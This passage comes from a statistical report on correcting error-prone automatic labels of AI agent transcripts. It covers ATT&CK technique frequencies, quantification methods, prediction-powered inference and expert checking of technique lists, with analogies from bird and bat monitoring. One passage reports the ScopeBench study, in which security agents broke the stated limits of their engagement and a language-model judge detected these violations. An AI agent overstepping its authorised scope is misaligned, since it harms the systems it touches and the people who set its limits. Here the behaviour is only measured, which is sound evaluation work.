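Analysts usually cut a negative estimate to zero. For one technique this always brings the estimate closer to the truth, but over many techniques it inflates the total. In the scattered example, 540 unused techniques each receive one false label on average, and the labeler has a sensitivity of 0.9. About 37% of the techniques receive no label, and each of these gets a corrected count of about −1.1 uses. A technique with two labels gets about +1.1. The positive and negative errors cancel on average, so the expected total is zero. Cutting the negative values to zero leaves only the positive errors, which add up to about 221 uses of techniques the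 agent never used.

Bayesian estimates with a separate flat prior for each technique do even worse, because their averages are always above zero. In this example they add up to about 950 uses. An analyst who wants a total, such as the number of uses within one tactic, should add the uncut estimates or use a model that learns from the data how rare most techniques are.

Counting the techniques with a positive corrected frequency also gives an unreliable coverage figure. In the scattered example, 143 of the unused techniques receive at least two labels each, so their corrected frequencies are positive even though the analyst knows the exact error rates.

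A negative estimate can also mean that the error rates do not fit the transcript. Chance alone can produce impossible values, which occurred in 4% of the simulations by Flor and colleagues. But they advise that it may be better not to correct until the analyst has checked where the error rates came from.

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ScopeBench* with transcripts of security agents. Each agent had a task that it could complete only by breaking the stated limits of the engagement. If the agent did not submit the secret code that proved completion, a language-model judge checked the transcript for violations. An expert who could not see the judge's verdicts labeled 100 of these transcripts. The judge caught all 36 violations and had an estimated false positive rate of 9.5%.

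For one model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, the judge reported violations in 16 of 172 transcripts, or 9.3%. This is below the false positive rate, so the correction reduced the figure to zero. But 36 of the 50 positive verdicts that the expert checked across all models were correct, and some of Trinity's 16 may be too, which someone could check by reading those transcripts.

The choice of audit data greatly affected the correction. On an earlier set of 100 transcripts, which included many cases where human annotators disagreed, the judge's false positive rate was 34.6%. Correcting with that rate would have reduced the judge's figure to zero for six of the eight models. Caldwell and colleagues instead used the rate from their own evaluation transcripts. They present the uncorrected results as the main finding and the corrected ones as a sensitivity analysis.

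### Correcting several labels at once

A single false positive rate may not be enough for techniques that look alike. If a labeler often mistakes technique A for technique B, the number of false labels for B depends on how often the agent uses A. A false positive rate for B measured on an agent that rarely used A would be too low for an agent that used A constantly. A confusion matrix for both techniques accounts for this.

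Suppose an agent took 1,000 actions, 900 using A and 100 using B. The labeler gives each action one label. It labels 5% of the A actions as B and 20% of the B actions as A.

| | Action uses A | Action uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeled A** | 95% | 20% |
| **Labeled B** | 5% | 80% |

The labeler assigns A to 855 + 20 = 875 actions and B to 45 + 80 = 125, so it overstates B by a quarter. To recover the true counts, the analyst solves two equations:

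- 0.95A + 0.20B = 875
- 0.05A + 0.80B = 125.

The solution is

- A = (0.80 × 875 − 0.20 × 125)/0.75 = 900
- B = (0.95 × 125 − 0.05 × 875)/0.75 = 100.

The divisor, 0.75, is the matrix's determinant, 0.95 × 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.05. With more techniques, the same calculation is π = M⁻¹q, where M is the confusion matrix, q is the list of observed frequencies and π is the list of true ones. For real transcripts, the matrix also needs a category for actions that use neither technique and, if necessary, one for actions that use both.

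Errors in the matrix's rates carry over to the corrected counts. If the 5% came from 10 errors in 200 audited uses of A, its 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. As the rate rises across that interval, the corrected count for B falls from 130 to 49. The calculation also becomes unstable when the labeler can barely distinguish the techniques. If it confused each with the other 45% of the time, the determinant would be 0.10, and moving 10 labels from one technique to the other would change each estimate by 100. In that case, it is better to merge the two techniques and report them as one category.

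A confusion matrix for a catalogue of 600 techniques would have 360,000 entries, even if every action had exactly one technique and one label. An audit of 3,000 actions provides one action for every 120 entries. The gaps are also systematic, because each column requires actions that really use its technique, and an agent that used 60 techniques provides none for the other 540.

Collecting 100 examples of each technique would take 60,000 expert-labeled actions, and the small error rates would still be uncertain. If the labeler never mistook A for one particular other technique in 100 examples, the true rate could still be 3%. At that rate, an agent that used A 900 times would get 27 false labels for a technique it may never have used. Lee and colleagues describe the matrix form of their estimator and warn that stable estimates for many categories may require additional assumptions about the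 matrix.

Small groups are more practical. The analyst can group techniques that have overlapping definitions, such as Develop Capabilities and Obtain Capabilities, or that the labeler confused in the audit. Each group gets its own small matrix, with an added category for "none of these". Three techniques plus "none" make a four-by-four matrix, which has only 12 rates to estimate because each column must add up to 100%. Planted examples can provide data for the columns of techniques that the agent rarely used. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing how the choice affects the result.

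Grouping look-alike techniques cannot remove every error, because most of the techniques that the best performer wrongly reported in the campaign study by Haque and colleagues were not look-alikes. Correcting those errors still requires either a false positive rate for each technique or a person to read the labels.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem in another way. They used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs of criticisms into four categories, but corrected only the proportions of matching and non-matching pairs. They then divided each of these two groups among its categories in the same proportions as the uncorrected labels. An ATT&CK analyst could similarly correct the frequency of a parent technique and divide it among its sub-techniques. The parent's frequency would be correct if the error rates used to correct it were accurate, but the split would keep any bias in the labeler's choice of sub-technique.

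### When the labeler assigns no labels

The formula cannot recover a technique's frequency if the labeler never marks that technique. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check reported no failures in 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With q = 0, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative for any labeler that does better than chance. If the check can never report such defects, r and f are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

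The cause was mostly in the software around the language model. In 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs, but the quality check didn't use them. It reported a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An analyst could have recovered some information by treating the notes as labels and auditing them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate near zero is uninformative about the true frequency. This holds when sensitivity is unknown or close to zero, as it was for their quality check, and for any technique that an ATT&CK classifier never learned to assign. But if a labeler has a demonstrated sensitivity of 0.8 for a technique and assigns it to none of 10,000 actions, the agent probably used the technique very rarely or never, provided the labeler's misses are independent. An analyst therefore needs evidence of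 sensitivity before concluding anything from a missing label. If the transcript contains no known uses of the technique, that evidence has to come from planted examples or other transcripts.

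## Quantification methods and estimators that use audited labels directly

Experts can label only a small share of an agent's actions, so every correction needs a justification for extending their findings to the rest. Quantification methods assume that the automatic labeler makes errors at the same rates on new transcripts as on older ones that experts have checked. Prediction-powered inference and similar estimators don't need that assumption, but they require a random audit of the new transcripts.

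### When only the mix changes

Quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how common each class is, without needing every label to be right. Its methods learn from expert-labeled calibration data, then estimate class frequencies in target data that experts haven't labeled. They usually assume that actions that use a technique look the same in both sets, and so do actions that don't, while the share of each may change. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, write this as a constant P(X|Y), where X is what the method observes about an action and Y is whether the action uses the technique. If this assumption holds, the automatic labeler's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in the target data as in the calibration data.

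In an invented example, 20% of the calibration actions use a technique. The labeler scores each action 0.8 or 0.05, and these scores are accurate probabilities for the calibration data, so 80% of the actions that score 0.8 use the technique. The labeler gives the high score to 80% of true uses and 5% of other actions. In the target data, 4% of 1,000 actions use the technique. The labeler gives 80 of them the high score (32 true uses and 48 false alarms) and 920 the low score.

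The uncorrected method, **classify-and-count**, counts the actions that score above 0.5 and gives 8%, twice the true frequency. Averaging the scores gives a worse estimate, 11%, because the scores still reflect a frequency of 20%.

**Adjusted count**, which George Forman introduced to machine learning in the 2000s, is the same as the Rogan–Gladen formula. It gives (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. A probabilistic version uses average scores instead of counts. The average score is 0.65 for true uses, 0.0875 for other actions and 0.11 in the target data, so the estimate is (0.11 − 0.0875)/(0.65 − 0.0875), which is also 4%.

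**Expectation-maximization**, which Saerens and colleagues adapted to this problem in 2002, alternates between two steps. It updates each action's probability to fit the current frequency estimate, then averages those probabilities to get a new estimate. With score p, calibration frequency π₀ and current estimate π, the updated probability is

p(π/π₀) / [p(π/π₀) + (1 − p)(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)].

The first round starts from the calibration frequency of 20%, so the scores don't change and their average is 11%. In the second round, π/π₀ is 0.11/0.20 = 0.55 and (1 − π)/(1 − π₀) is 0.89/0.80 = 1.1125. An action with a score of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.44/(0.44 + 0.2225) = 0.66, and one with a score of 0.05 gets 0.025. The new average is (80 × 0.664 + 920 × 0.0254)/1,000, or 7.6%. The third round gives 6.1%, and later rounds approach 4%. At 4%, an action with a score of 0.8 has a 40% probability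 of using the technique.

When a labeler answers only yes or no, this method adds little, because it gives the same estimate as adjusted count except that it stops at zero where adjusted count would go negative. It can use more information when the labeler gives a range of scores, but those scores must be accurate probabilities on the calibration data. A language model's stated confidence may not be an accurate probability, so the analyst should check it against expert labels first.

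**Distribution matching** finds the mix of true uses and other actions that best reproduces the target data. Suppose the labeler outputs low, medium or high confidence for each action. In the calibration data, true uses divide 10%, 20% and 70% among these levels, and other actions divide 90%, 8% and 2%. If the target actions divide 86%, 8.6% and 5.4%, a technique frequency of 5% fits exactly.

The fit can also expose a broken assumption without new expert labels. If the target actions instead divided 80%, 17% and 3%, the high-confidence share would imply a frequency of about 1.5% and the medium-confidence share 75%. No single frequency fits both shares, so the actions must look different from those in the calibration data. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because the method could not distinguish new look-alikes with high scores from true uses.

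### Tests with many or rare classes

Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 quantification methods on 40 data sets, in more than 5 million runs. For two-class problems, they varied one class's frequency from 5% to 90% in the training data and from 0% to 90% in the test data. Classify-and-count missed the true frequency by an average of about 26 percentage points, adjusted count by 14, expectation-maximization by 7, and Median Sweep, one of the best methods, by 5.

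Median Sweep applies adjusted count at many score thresholds, ignores those where sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by less than 0.25, and takes the median of the remaining estimates. It does better than adjusted count at a single threshold because it avoids dividing by very small numbers. It requires an ATT&CK labeler that produces scores. Even with scores, an average error of 5 percentage points is 500 actions in 10,000, far more than most techniques' true count. The test included some rare classes, but common ones dominate the average error.

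Errors were larger with three to five classes. The best methods, including expectation-maximization, estimated all classes together. Estimating each class separately against the rest and then rescaling the results to add to 100% was not competitive, even when Median Sweep was used for the separate estimates.

ATT&CK labeling differs from those tests because one action can involve several techniques. Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022), in *Multi-Label Quantification*, studied this kind of problem on 15 data sets with 6 to 983 classes. They compared correcting each class separately with a joint correction, which works as follows:

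1. Draw thousands of artificial samples from the labeled data, with many different mixes of classes.
2. Estimate the frequency of every class in each sample with a simple method.
3. Train a regression model to predict the true frequencies of all classes from the full set of estimates.
4. Estimate the frequencies in the target data with the same simple method, and correct them with the regression model.

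The table gives the average error per class in percentage points. The columns show how far the class mix in the test samples differed from the mix in the training data. In every row, the underlying classifiers treat each class separately.

| Method | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify-and-count | 4.9 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Adjusted count, class by class | 7.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
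| Classify-and-count with joint correction | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Adjusted count with joint correction | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Adjusting each class separately was worse than not correcting, probably because sensitivity and the false positive rate are both close to zero for many rare classes, so the formula divides by the small and uncertain difference between them. The test samples also had only 100 items each, so a single wrong label changed a frequency by one percentage point.

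Joint correction helped most in the data set with the most classes, 983. When the class mix had changed little, it cut the average error of classify-and-count there from 10.4 to 1.0 percentage points. However, the average class in that data set applies to only 1.9% of items, so a one-point error is still about half of a typical class's frequency.

The method would currently be hard to use for ATT&CK. Eleven of the 15 data sets had more than 1,000 labeled training items, and the one with 983 classes had about 13,000. Moreo and colleagues also removed classes with fewer than five training examples, which would exclude many of the techniques that inflate a coverage count. The regression learns which classes occur together, and this pattern may not hold for a new agent. If every agent in the calibration data that stole credentials also moved to other machines, the regression might predict lateral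 movement for an agent that stole credentials but did not move.

### When a new agent or environment breaks the assumption

Stable appearance can fail in two main ways for agents. A new model may write its own scripts where an older one ran well-known tools, so the labeler recognizes fewer true uses of a technique. A new environment may contain harmless activity that resembles a technique, such as routine administration, so the labeler assigns more false labels.

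Suppose an audit of an older agent found a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.001. The table shows what happens if an analyst uses those rates to correct an estimate from 10,000 actions after each kind of change.

| What changed | Labels | Corrected estimate | True uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commands lower sensitivity to 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| New look-alikes raise the false positive rate to 0.005 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

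The two agents have identical label counts and corrected estimates, yet one used the technique 100 times and the other never did. No calculation based on the yes-or-no labels alone can distinguish them.

An automatic labeler's accuracy can depend on which model's output it labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this for language models that grade other models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, using Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate). On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, with a 95% interval for the gap of 0.13 to 0.46. On mathematics questions, J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, and the interval for the gap included zero.

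Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. Sharing requires an interval for the difference that includes zero, but such an interval doesn't prove that sharing is safe. J is also too coarse for rare techniques. In the look-alike example, it falls only from 0.799 to 0.795, although the corrected estimate is off by 50 uses. An ATT&CK auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

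F1 and accuracy are also poor tests of stability, since both depend on how common the class is. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used a language model to tell officials from members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. In Brockton, Massachusetts, its accuracy was 90.8%, above the overall 87.7%, but its F1 was 0.711, the lowest of any city. Members of the public were 17% of the speakers in Brockton's test data, which made that class harder to identify.

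A practical check for one technique has three steps:

1. Correct the label count with the old error rates, and calculate what these imply for label precision and missed uses. In the example, they imply that 80% of the 50 labels are correct and that the labeler missed about 10 uses.
2. Have experts read a random 20 of the 50 labels. About 16 should be correct. If new look-alikes caused the labels, none will be.
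3. Have experts search the unlabeled actions for misses, reading those that a broad second labeler flags and a sample of the rest. If the new agent writes unfamiliar commands, there will be about 60 misses instead of 10.

Both the second and third steps are necessary. With the unfamiliar commands, 40 of the 50 labels are correct, the same 80% that the old rates imply, so reading labels alone would not reveal the problem.

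### Estimators that need only a random audit

In an audit, experts label a random sample of the new transcripts. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) takes the automatic labeler's estimate for the actions outside the audit and subtracts the labeler's average error in the audit. The result is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the labeler is, as long as the audit sample is random and the experts' labels are correct.

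For example, suppose experts audit 500 of 10,000 actions for a common technique.

| | Labeler marks it | Labeler does not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique used** | 90 | 15 |
| **Technique not used** | 30 | 365 |

The labeler marks 24% of the audited actions (120 of 500), but only 21% use the technique (105 of 500), so it overstates the frequency by 3 percentage points. Among the other 9,500 actions, it marks 26%. The estimate is therefore 26% − 3% = 23%.

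Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which in this report's notation is

q(1 − q)/n + (d − b²)/m,

where q is the share marked among the n unaudited actions, m is the number of audited actions, d is the share of audited actions on which the labeler and the experts disagree, and b is the labeler's average error. Here d is 45/500 = 0.09 and b is 0.03. The variance is 0.26 × 0.74/9,500 + 0.0891/500, or about 0.000198. Its square root is 0.0141, so the 95% interval is 23% plus or minus 2.8 points, or 20.2% to 25.8%.

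The tuned form, PPI++, starts from the experts' estimate and adds a weighted adjustment:

expert share in the audit + λ × (labeler's share outside the audit − labeler's share in the audit).

A weight λ of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 leaves out the labeler's marks. The best weight depends on how closely those marks follow the experts' labels. In the example it is 0.675, so the estimate is 21% + 0.675 × (26% − 24%), or about 22.4%.

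For yes-or-no labels, simple arithmetic gives the same answer. The labeler marks 25.9% of the 10,000 actions as using the technique. In the audit, 75% of marked actions (90 of 120) and 3.9% of unmarked ones (15 of 380) use it. The estimate is 0.259 × 0.75 + 0.741 × 0.039, again about 22.4%. This is the Begg–Greenes calculation, which medical researchers use when only selected patients have biopsies. The table compares it with the alternatives on the same data.

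| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 21.0% | 17.4% to 24.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 23.6% | 20.1% to 27.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23.0% | 20.2% to 25.8% |
| PPI++ | 22.4% | 19.9% to 24.8% |

PPI++ gives the shortest interval, about a third shorter than the one from the experts' labels alone. Without the automatic labeler, experts would need to audit about 1,060 actions instead of 500 to get the same precision.

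### Why these estimators gain little for rare techniques

The benefit of the labeler depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the experts' labels. With m audited actions and n others, the variance of PPI++ is approximately

[π(1 − π)/m] × [1 − ρ²n/(n + m)].

The first factor is the variance from the experts' labels alone, and the second is the reduction from the labeler. When the agent rarely uses a technique, even a low false positive rate produces enough false labels to make ρ² small.

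In the earlier example, a technique has 60 labels in 10,000 actions, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.004. If the agent used it 25 times, ρ² is 0.26. With an audit of 1,000 random actions, the estimated number of uses would be accurate to within about 31 using the experts' labels alone and about 27 using PPI++, so even the PPI++ interval would include zero. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would have twice the variance of using the experts' labels alone, because there are more labeling errors than real uses.

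Such an audit also has an 8% chance of containing no real uses. In that case, PPI++ sets its weight to zero and estimates that the agent never used the technique. The usual variance formula also gives zero, so the interval has no width. By the rule of three, the agent could still have used the technique up to about 30 times. An audit of a technique that the agent never used always contains no real uses either, so a random audit can't show whether a rare technique belongs on the list.

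A better audit checks every labeled action and only a sample of the rest. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows this kind of unequal sampling as long as the analyst knows each action's probability of selection. It replaces the machine label for each action with

machine label + (expert label − machine label)/selection probability

if experts checked the action, and keeps the machine label if they didn't. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the technique's frequency.

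Suppose experts read all 60 labeled actions and 940 of the 9,940 unlabeled ones, for the same total of 1,000, and find that 20 of the labels are correct. Each miss in the unlabeled sample counts as 9,940/940, or about 10.6 uses. The estimate is therefore 20 uses if they find no misses, 31 if they find one and 41 if they find two. Its standard error is about 7 uses, compared with 13 for PPI++ with 1,000 random checks.

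Egami and colleagues designed the method for social scientists who want to use machine labels in regressions. An ATT&CK analyst could use the corrected values in a regression to estimate, for example, whether a technique is more common in longer runs. The corrected values make sense only as inputs to an average or a regression, since a checked miss counts as 10.6 and a false label with a low selection probability would be strongly negative.

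### Comparisons with Rogan–Gladen

Several 2026 studies compare these estimators with Rogan–Gladen, mostly for language models that judge other models' output. Chen and colleagues simulated data sets of 2,000 items with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. The true frequency ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. Nearly all the corrected methods produced 90% intervals that contained the true value about 90% of the time, but Rogan–Gladen's intervals were so wide that they tended to contain it more often. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

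They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. The three data sets had 414 to 494 votes each, and a random 10% served as the audit. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. The table summarizes the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Average width, in percentage points | Share containing the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood and an equivalent estimator | 27 to 30 | About 90% |
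| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 | Slightly over 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |
| No correction | Not comparable | As low as 0% |

The judges did little to narrow even the best of these intervals. A standard interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. In some comparisons the judges were barely better than guessing, so their ρ² was close to zero.

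Maximum likelihood estimates the frequency, sensitivity and false positive rate together by finding the values that make the audit results and the remaining machine labels most probable. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and the same random audit, maximum likelihood is as precise in large samples as PPI++ and more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the audit only to estimate error rates and leaves out how many true uses the experts found.

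Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits on the error rates. Their constrained maximum likelihood method calculates 75% credible intervals for sensitivity and the false positive rate from the audit, then searches only within them. This introduces some bias but keeps a small audit from producing implausible error rates. On real data sets of toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the benefit of 10% more expert labels. A version that also divides items by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains in the smallest audits.

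Limits based on so little data are risky for rare techniques. If the audit contains no true uses, the 75% interval for sensitivity comes entirely from the flat prior and runs from 12.5% to 87.5%. That interval would exclude the 90% sensitivity of the labeler in the scattered example.

Reliable outside knowledge of the error rates would help more. Under Shen and colleagues' formulas, knowing both rates exactly would narrow the margin for the 60-label technique from 27 uses to about 17, enough for the interval to exclude zero. But an error of only 0.001 in the assumed false positive rate would shift the estimate by about 9 uses, while an error of 0.1 in the assumed sensitivity would shift it by about 2.

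*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Its test converts the limit into a machine-label rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in the error rates. For the 60-label technique, with error rates estimated from 100 true uses and 1,000 negatives, the label count would have to be below 82 to support a claim that the agent used the technique in under 1% of actions, and below 44 for a claim of under 0.5%. The 60 labels therefore support the first claim but not the second. Tests based on prediction-powered inference detected low failure rates more often, but Feng and colleagues prefer their own because it shows how the judge's errors affect the decision.

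These studies agree that uncorrected labels are unreliable and that tuned estimators use a random audit better than Rogan–Gladen does. Their results for Rogan–Gladen's intervals differ because of the calibration data. In their tests, Chen and colleagues drew the audit from the same data they were estimating, so Rogan–Gladen was imprecise but roughly unbiased, and its intervals contained the true value too often. In simulations of model comparisons, Fiedler applied one model's error rates to another model. This introduced a bias that the intervals did not include, so they contained the true value too rarely.

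In Fiedler's simulations, the true difference between the two models was 5 percentage points. When the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both models with the same error rates gave a worse estimate than no correction. On the real biology questions, this shared correction put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. PPI++ remained much more reliable in the simulations because it used a separate audit for each model, which requires more expert labeling.

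Shen and colleagues' smaller errors are consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof that no estimator of the usual kind can be more precise than PPI++ in large samples, because the proof does not cover biased methods. Bias matters less in small audits, where random error is large. With a large enough audit, a method with wrong fixed limits would do worse than PPI++.

The lowest frequency Chen and colleagues simulated was 10%, which would be 1,000 uses in a transcript of 10,000 actions. Their results are a good guide for an agent's most common techniques. For the rare techniques that determine coverage, which actions are audited matters more than which estimator is used.

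### Matching the method to the data

| Situation | Suitable method | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of the target transcripts, common technique | PPI++ or maximum likelihood | The audit is random and the experts are right |
| Rare technique with few enough labels to read | Check every label and a sample of unlabeled actions, then use design-based weights | The analyst knows every selection probability |
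| No random audit of the target, yes-or-no labels | Adjusted count (Rogan–Gladen), after checking some labels and searching for misses | Both error rates carry over |
| No random audit of the target, but the labeler gives scores | Median Sweep, expectation-maximization or distribution matching | Scores for true uses and for other actions keep the same distributions |
| Many techniques and thousands of labeled actions from varied agents | Joint correction by regression | Techniques occur together in similar patterns in the target |
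| Small audit and good outside evidence about error rates | Constrained maximum likelihood | The limits contain the true error rates |
| Claim that a frequency is below a limit | Feng and colleagues' test, or an upper limit from PPI++ | The audit contains enough true uses and errors for the normal approximation |
| No true uses in a random audit | An upper bound from the rule of three | The audited actions are independent |

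## Correcting the number of techniques

The most reliable way to correct a technique count is to have experts look for one real use of each listed technique. Statistical models can replace some of this expert review, but they are least reliable for techniques with few labels, which are the ones most in doubt. Checking the list can't reveal techniques missing from it, so their number must be estimated separately.

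### Why corrected frequencies do not give a count

In the scattered example, counting every technique with a positive corrected frequency would include 143 that the agent never used.

A significance test is stricter but has a similar problem. An unused technique in that example gets one false label on average and has a 1.9% chance of getting four or more, so a test at the 5% level would require at least four labels. About 10 of the 540 unused techniques would still pass, and a technique that the agent used once would have only a 7% chance of passing.

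American wildlife regulators have used this kind of test for endangered bats. Surveyors record bat calls overnight, and software assigns a species to each recording. The software then calculates a p-value for each species' presence, accounting for how often it confuses one species with another. Ford, De La Cruz and colleagues, in *Second Guessing the Maximum Likelihood Estimator Values for Bat Surveys*, describe the standard as a p-value below 0.05, regardless of how many recordings the software assigned to the species.

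The test often misses rare bats. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Approved Programs* (2025), the software does not reliably give a p-value below 0.05 for a rare species that is present but has fewer than 15 recordings in a night. If the software labels any recordings as the species but the p-value is above 0.05, surveyors must ignore the p-value and either assume the species is present or examine the recordings themselves. In *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species*, Hopp, Solick and colleagues (2025) based the title's conclusion on simulated survey nights with 1,120 recordings of nine species.

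### Checking the list technique by technique

An agent covers a technique if it used it once, so experts need to find only one real use:

1. For each listed technique, collect all the actions that carry its label. Put the best-supported ones first, judging by the labeler's confidence score or by whether tool output shows the technique at work.
2. Have an expert read the first action in context and decide whether it meets the claim's definition of use.
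3. If it does, ask a second expert to check the same action. If both agree, mark the technique as confirmed and go on to the next technique.
4. If it does not, read the next action. Continue until the experts confirm one or have rejected them all.

In *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) recommend almost the same procedure for lists of bird species made with BirdNET, a program that identifies birds in sound recordings. A person listens to each species' detections from the highest confidence score down and stops at the first correct one.

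Confirming a common technique takes little time, because the first action read is usually enough. In the scattered example, confirming the 60 real techniques would add only about 60 readings to the 540 needed to reject the false ones.

The number of confirmed techniques is a lower bound on coverage if the experts are right. It leaves out techniques that the agent used but the labeler never marked. It also leaves out techniques that the agent used but the labeler marked only in the wrong places. A rejected technique is therefore one with no correct label, and the agent may still have used it. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* (2025) allows for the same combination of missed and false detections in animal recordings.

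Expert mistakes can inflate the count, because every false label gives an expert another chance to confirm a technique wrongly. Suppose an expert wrongly accepts 2% of false labels, close to the single-reviewer error rate at Pinterest. Each of the 30 look-alikes in the earlier example has 18 false labels, so the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.98^18, or 30%. About nine of the 30 would be wrongly confirmed. If a second expert made independent mistakes at the same rate, requiring both to agree would reduce the expected number to about 0.2. Two experts may be misled by the same ambiguous command, so the real improvement will be smaller.

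Some techniques have too many labels for experts to read them all. If experts read a random 60 of a technique's 500 labels and reject every one, up to 5% of the labels, or 25, could still be correct by the rule of three. The auditor should mark such a technique as unresolved.

Many labels for a technique don't prove that it belongs on the list. In a test of *acoupi* (2025), software for running sound classifiers on small field devices, the classifier BirdNET reported a broad-winged hawk 164 times in a British roof garden, although the species does not occur in the United Kingdom. The highest confidence score among these reports was 0.99.

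It is also unsafe to keep an entry because it seems plausible. For *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings*, made in Gothenburg, Sweden, researchers lowered BirdNET's minimum confidence score from 0.85 to 0.80. This added 15 species with one or two detections each, and an expert found that every detection was false. The team then picked nine low-scoring species that were likely to live at the sites. The expert listened to 442 recordings labeled as those species and rejected all of them too.

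Removing entries that should be impossible can save time, but it may also remove real ones. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) describes a filter that removed 517 detections of nine species at a zoo in Abu Dhabi because the species were implausible there. Some detections may have been correct, since the zoo could have kept those birds.

### How much checking changed one species list

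Fairbairn and colleagues placed a recorder on a roof in Munich and collected 930 one-minute recordings. Two experts listened to all of them and identified 23 species. With its default settings, BirdNET listed 93 species, including all 23, for a list precision of 25%.

The best settings, which included a minimum confidence score of 0.8, cut the list to 20 species. Of these, 18 were on the experts' list, which also had five species that BirdNET missed. The researchers then listened to the detections of the two species that weren't on the experts' list. The only house martin detection was false, but all 14 song thrush detections were correct, so the experts had overlooked a species. After this check, 19 of BirdNET's 20 species were correct, and 24 species were known to be present.

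With the minimum score lowered to 0.54, BirdNET would have missed only two of the experts' species but listed nine more false ones. Fairbairn and colleagues found that dropping species with a single detection and checking those with ten or fewer brought this longer list closer to the experts' list. For an ATT&CK list, checking single detections instead of dropping them would be safer, since an agent may need a technique only once.

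The Munich results come from one site, and the researchers chose the best settings after seeing the experts' answers. Funosas, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of BirdNET to infer European bird communities*, tested BirdNET on 629 recordings from 194 sites. With the best single confidence threshold for each of three data sets, 59% to 68% of the species BirdNET listed for a recording were correct, and it found only 30% to 51% of the species present. Setting a confidence threshold is therefore a poor substitute for checking the list.

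### A worked example with a sample

Suppose a labeler lists 120 techniques. Of these, 70 have five or more labels and 50 have fewer. The experts check all 70 in the first group and a random 20 of the 50 in the second.

| Group | Listed | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated number used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more labels | 70 | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| One to four labels | 50 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 120 | 90 | 71 | 83 |

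The experts confirm 8 of the 20 sampled techniques, or 40%, so about 20 of the 50 were probably used. The estimated total is 63 + 20 = 83, and the list's precision is 83/120, or 69%.

The interval depends only on the group of 50, because the experts checked every technique in the other group. To find it, the analyst asks how many of the 50 could have been used without making the sample result very unlikely:

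- If 11 were used, the chance of confirming 8 or more in the sample would be 1.6%. With 12, it would be 3.5%.
- If 30 were used, the chance of confirming 8 or fewer would be 2.0%. With 29, it would be 3.5%.

Keeping the numbers for which both chances are at least 2.5% gives a 95% interval of 12 to 29. Adding the 63 confirmed techniques gives 75 to 92, and a list precision of 63% to 77%. These calculations use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. An ordinary binomial interval would be wider, at 10 to 32 for the group of 50, because it doesn't account for the 20 cases the experts have already settled.

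Both 71 and 83 are worth publishing. The experts found evidence for 71 techniques, while 83 is an estimate that includes techniques nobody has checked. Neither figure includes techniques missing from the list.

In this example, the experts could remove the sampling uncertainty with little extra work by checking the 30 unchecked techniques. Each has at most four labels, so this would take no more than 120 readings. Sampling makes more sense when several hundred techniques have only a few labels each.

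### Estimating the total from label counts

If experts can't check the list, an analyst can estimate the probability that the agent used each technique and add up the probabilities. The calculation needs four quantities:

- ψ, the share of the catalogue that the agent used
- c, the average number of correct labels that a used technique receives
- Nf, the average number of false labels per technique, which is the number of actions times the false positive rate
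- k, the number of labels that the technique received.

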